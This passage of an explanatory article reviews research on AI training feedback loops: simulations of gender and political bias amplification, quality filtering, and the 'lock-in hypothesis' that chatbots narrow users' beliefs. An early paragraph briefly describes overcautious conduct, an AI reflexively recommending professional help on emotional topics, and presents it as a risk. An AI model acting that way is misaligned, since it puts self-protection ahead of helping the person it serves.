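The idea that the loop strengthens any particular moral preference is conjecture. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how much of a released model's value-laden training data was written or ranked by earlier models, or whether any leaning grows from one generation to the next. Such a leaning could persist because reward models inherit some preferences from their base models, but Anthropic can also change the instructions, data and judge between generations.

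Small leanings in a filter are worth taking seriously because, as Askell and colleagues write in the constitution, training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself. For example, a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional topic might teach Claude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping the person. A filter that consistently favoured such recommendations could have the same effect, even if nobody wrote the rule.

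A written constitution also offers some protection, because people can read, criticise and revise it, whereas a reward model's unlisted preferences are harder to inspect. Askell and colleagues expect that parts of the constitution will later look mistaken, and they want people to be able to correct a model's mistaken views "before they proliferate". But the constitution relies more on judgment than on strict rules, so its effect depends heavily on how Claude interprets it when writing or judging a response, and two models could follow the same text and still prefer different advice about divorce.

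### Three simulated loops

Real chains are hard to trace, so researchers also simulate them by repeatedly training small models on generated text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) measured differences in how well models recognised the professions of men and women. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) tracked several properties of the text, including its political lean. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied grammar and is the only one of the three to include a filter.

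| Simulation | Filter in the loop | Models | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proskurina and colleagues | None | One, 0.5 billion parameters | 5 after training on human text |
| Kovač and colleagues | None | Four, 1 to 1.7 billion parameters | 20 |
| Guo and colleagues | None, random or quality-based | Two, 7 billion parameters | 10 |

Even without a filter, a feedback loop can change the data, because each model reproduces some patterns more readily than others. The first two simulations have no filter, so they show this effect but not what selection contributes.

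### Gender gaps

Proskurina and colleagues began with 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. They trained a model on these, had it write new biographies, trained on those and repeated the process. The model wrote biographies either by continuing the first 30 tokens of real ones or after seeing three examples. In one version of the loop, each round continued training the model from the previous round. In the other, each round restarted from the same initial model, so only the generated text carried over.

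In the test, the model had to choose between a person's real profession and a similar one. The table gives the typical difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, in percentage points. Round 0 is the model trained only on human text.

| Version of the loop | Round 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
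| Same model, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Restarted model, real openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted model, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Generated text widened the gap in every version, but not steadily. In the third row, nearly all of the increase came in the first round of training on generated text. In the second row, the gap rose and then almost returned to its starting point. By then the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, had dropped from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

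The average also combines opposite changes, since the loop strengthened many existing associations and weakened others. In the first version, the model's advantage in recognising female nurses over male ones grew from 9 to 43 points, and its advantage for male attorneys over female ones grew from 21 to 49. For rappers, however, the advantage for men fell from 15 to 5 points, and for interior designers the advantage for women fell from 30 to 21.

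The researchers call the result "fairness collapse" and argue that it appears before ordinary tests detect a problem. The first round supports this, since the gap in the first version rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely changed. They also cite improved perplexity, but they measured it on each round's own training data. Generated biographies are probably easier to predict than human ones, so the improvement is weak evidence about the model's general ability.

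### Political lean

Kovač and colleagues used tweets by US senators. A language model rated each tweet's political lean, and the researchers built five datasets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tweets came from the left-leaning group. In each generation, they trained a fresh base model on a sample from a shared pool, then added new tweets written by that model to the pool, along with new human ones.

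After 20 generations, the direction of the change depended on the starting data:

- Data that leaned strongly left or right produced more moderate tweets.
- Data that leaned moderately left produced tweets that leaned further left.
- Data that leaned moderately right produced tweets that leaned left.

A pull towards one point somewhat left of centre would explain all three results, although the researchers did not test this. The pull could come from the base models or from what the rating model scores as neutral. The tweets also became less varied, which the average does not show. The share of neutral tweets tended to rise and the shares of extreme left and right tweets fell, while the shares of moderate tweets stayed about the same.

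The amount of generated text mattered in the researchers' other experiments. On a general Twitter dataset, quality and diversity hardly changed when one-sixteenth of the newly added text was generated. Losses in both grew with that share and levelled off at about half. This agrees with the theorems in which fresh data limits how far a loop can drift.

Each kind of text also changed mostly independently of the others. The researchers ran 200 loops on mixtures of Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter text and tested which properties of the original data predicted later losses. They found 21 significant effects, but only three linked a property of one site's text to losses in another's. Moral advice on forums could therefore become more uniform while encyclopedia articles changed little, and a measurement averaged over all the text might miss the change.

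### A loop with a quality filter

In each generation of the simulation by Guo and colleagues, a model wrote 50,000 passages. The researchers kept all of them, a random 70% or the best 70%, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on what remained. To select the best passages, a larger model checked whether each one contained recoverable information, was consistent and could survive summarising. This resembles a real quality filter, but it is more lenient, since pretraining filters commonly keep 10%.

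One measure was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Collections of human writing averaged 0.43, and the starting text scored 0.41. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. With random filtering, it ended at nearly the same level, 0.33. With the quality filter, it was 0.48 after ten generations, so the choice of passages prevented the decline, not the smaller number of them.

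Irregular verb forms also declined less with the filter, falling by 15% rather than 43%. But after ten generations, the filtered text had more regular verbs and more consistent sentence structures than the human writing used for comparison.

In the unfiltered loop, rare sentence structures lost the most diversity. The rarest quarter kept 32% of its diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Structures that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, while purely grammatical ones lasted 8.7. Preachers and campaigners rely on rhetorical questions, so persuasive writing might lose its usual form before neutral description does. The simulation did not test this on moral texts.

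These results are compatible with the theorems in which filtering narrows the data, because Guo and colleagues rewarded passages for communicating clearly and measured grammar, not viewpoints. A filter could keep sentences well formed for many generations while one moral tradition gradually replaced the others. No published simulation appears to have tracked moral perspectives through repeated selection by a reward model.

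### How filters treat human and machine-written comments

A loop on the open web also requires machine-written text to pass the filters. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, tested this with comments on nearly 7,500 YouTube videos. The human comments dated from 2018 and 2019, before AI-written comments became common. The machine-written comments came from 35 language models used in several ways, from a single model responding to a video to a group of models, each assigned a different theme or tone.

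They joined the comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens and applied steps modelled on IBM's and NVIDIA's data pipelines, which removed duplicates, near-duplicates in meaning, and text with unusual readability or perplexity. The human comments and those from the group of models with assigned themes had the highest retention rates, so the filters showed no general preference for machine-written text. The single model's comments were the least varied, and this repetition probably lowered their retention rate.

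Two classifiers then rated the surviving documents. Their ratings for educational value were similar for human and machine-written text. For document quality, the comments that models wrote without assigned themes clustered in the middle category, while human comments were more spread out. Removing only the lowest category might therefore favour machine-written text, while keeping only the highest might favour human text. Tripto and colleagues did not train a model from scratch on the filtered documents, so their study doesn't show how either choice would affect the next generation of models.

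The comparison also somewhat favored machine-written text, because the assigned themes came from clusters of real comments on the same videos and the human sample contained only top-ranked comments that had passed spam and toxicity checks. Still, the result suggests that ordinary filters can't reliably keep varied machine-written text out of training data.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Models can also influence later training data through people. Users may adopt ideas from a chatbot, and their messages and preferences may then help train its successor. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop could entrench beliefs, including false ones. They define lock-in as a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persists while alternatives fade.

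In one mathematical model, users repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, each with some random error. An AI system combines their beliefs and reports the result. Users treat that report as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI system then learns from their increased confidence.

Suppose there are n users, the AI system gives each user's belief a weight of a, and each user gives the AI system's belief a weight of b. A weight of 1 means that they trust it as much as their own. Each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

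n × a × b.

If this number is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from new measurements grows only linearly. Early errors then outweigh everything learned later, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If the number is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the right answer. With 100 users, weights of 0.11 are enough for lock-in, since 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21.

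People may give less weight to the views of a larger group, so a large group does not guarantee lock-in. Qiu and colleagues also note that fact-checking, and knowledge that an AI system gains independently of its users, could counteract lock-in. Moral questions may have no measurable right answer, in which case the relevant prediction is that variety in people's views disappears.

The model raises a problem for reward models, although it has no data filter. Developers usually treat preference data as evidence of what people independently want. If earlier models have changed what raters prefer, a new reward model will partly reproduce those models' influence, even when every rating comes from a person.

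The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano, each playing a person with an opinion on a controversial topic. Another copy played an expert who saw and summarised everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. For example, opinions on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court began in two opposing groups and ended close together after 200 rounds. But the researchers told the agents how much to trust the expert, and people might defer less than language models do.

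### What conversations with ChatGPT show

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They removed about 98,000 conversations that looked automated, extracted the concepts that people mentioned and selected the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They arranged all the concepts in a tree, with related ones on nearby branches. Diversity is high when two randomly chosen concepts tend to be far apart in the tree.

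Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. These trends therefore do not consistently support the simple claim that using chatbots makes people's concerns more uniform.

The second test looked for sudden changes when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, should not alter the trend on exactly that date. The trend in value-laden diversity turned downward at all three switches the researchers could test, and each change was statistically significant. Other measures of diversity mostly showed the same pattern, but the results were less clear for the last GPT-3.5 version.

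The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users to check that the change did not simply come from different people joining. All six measures of diversity fell after version changes, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. The main measure for value-laden concepts just missed significance (p = 0.07).

This is suggestive evidence that new versions affected what people wrote, but it doesn't establish that a feedback loop was responsible. A new version can differ in style, ability and willingness to answer, and any of these could change which subjects people raise. The test can't separate such effects from those of training on newer human data. It also measures the concepts in people's messages, which may change even if their beliefs don't. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred.

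They suggest that AI companies randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter its answers. Either experiment could show whether the answers change people's views. To test whether those changes affect filtering, researchers could then collect preference data from each group, train a separate reward model on each set and compare which moral essays the models select.
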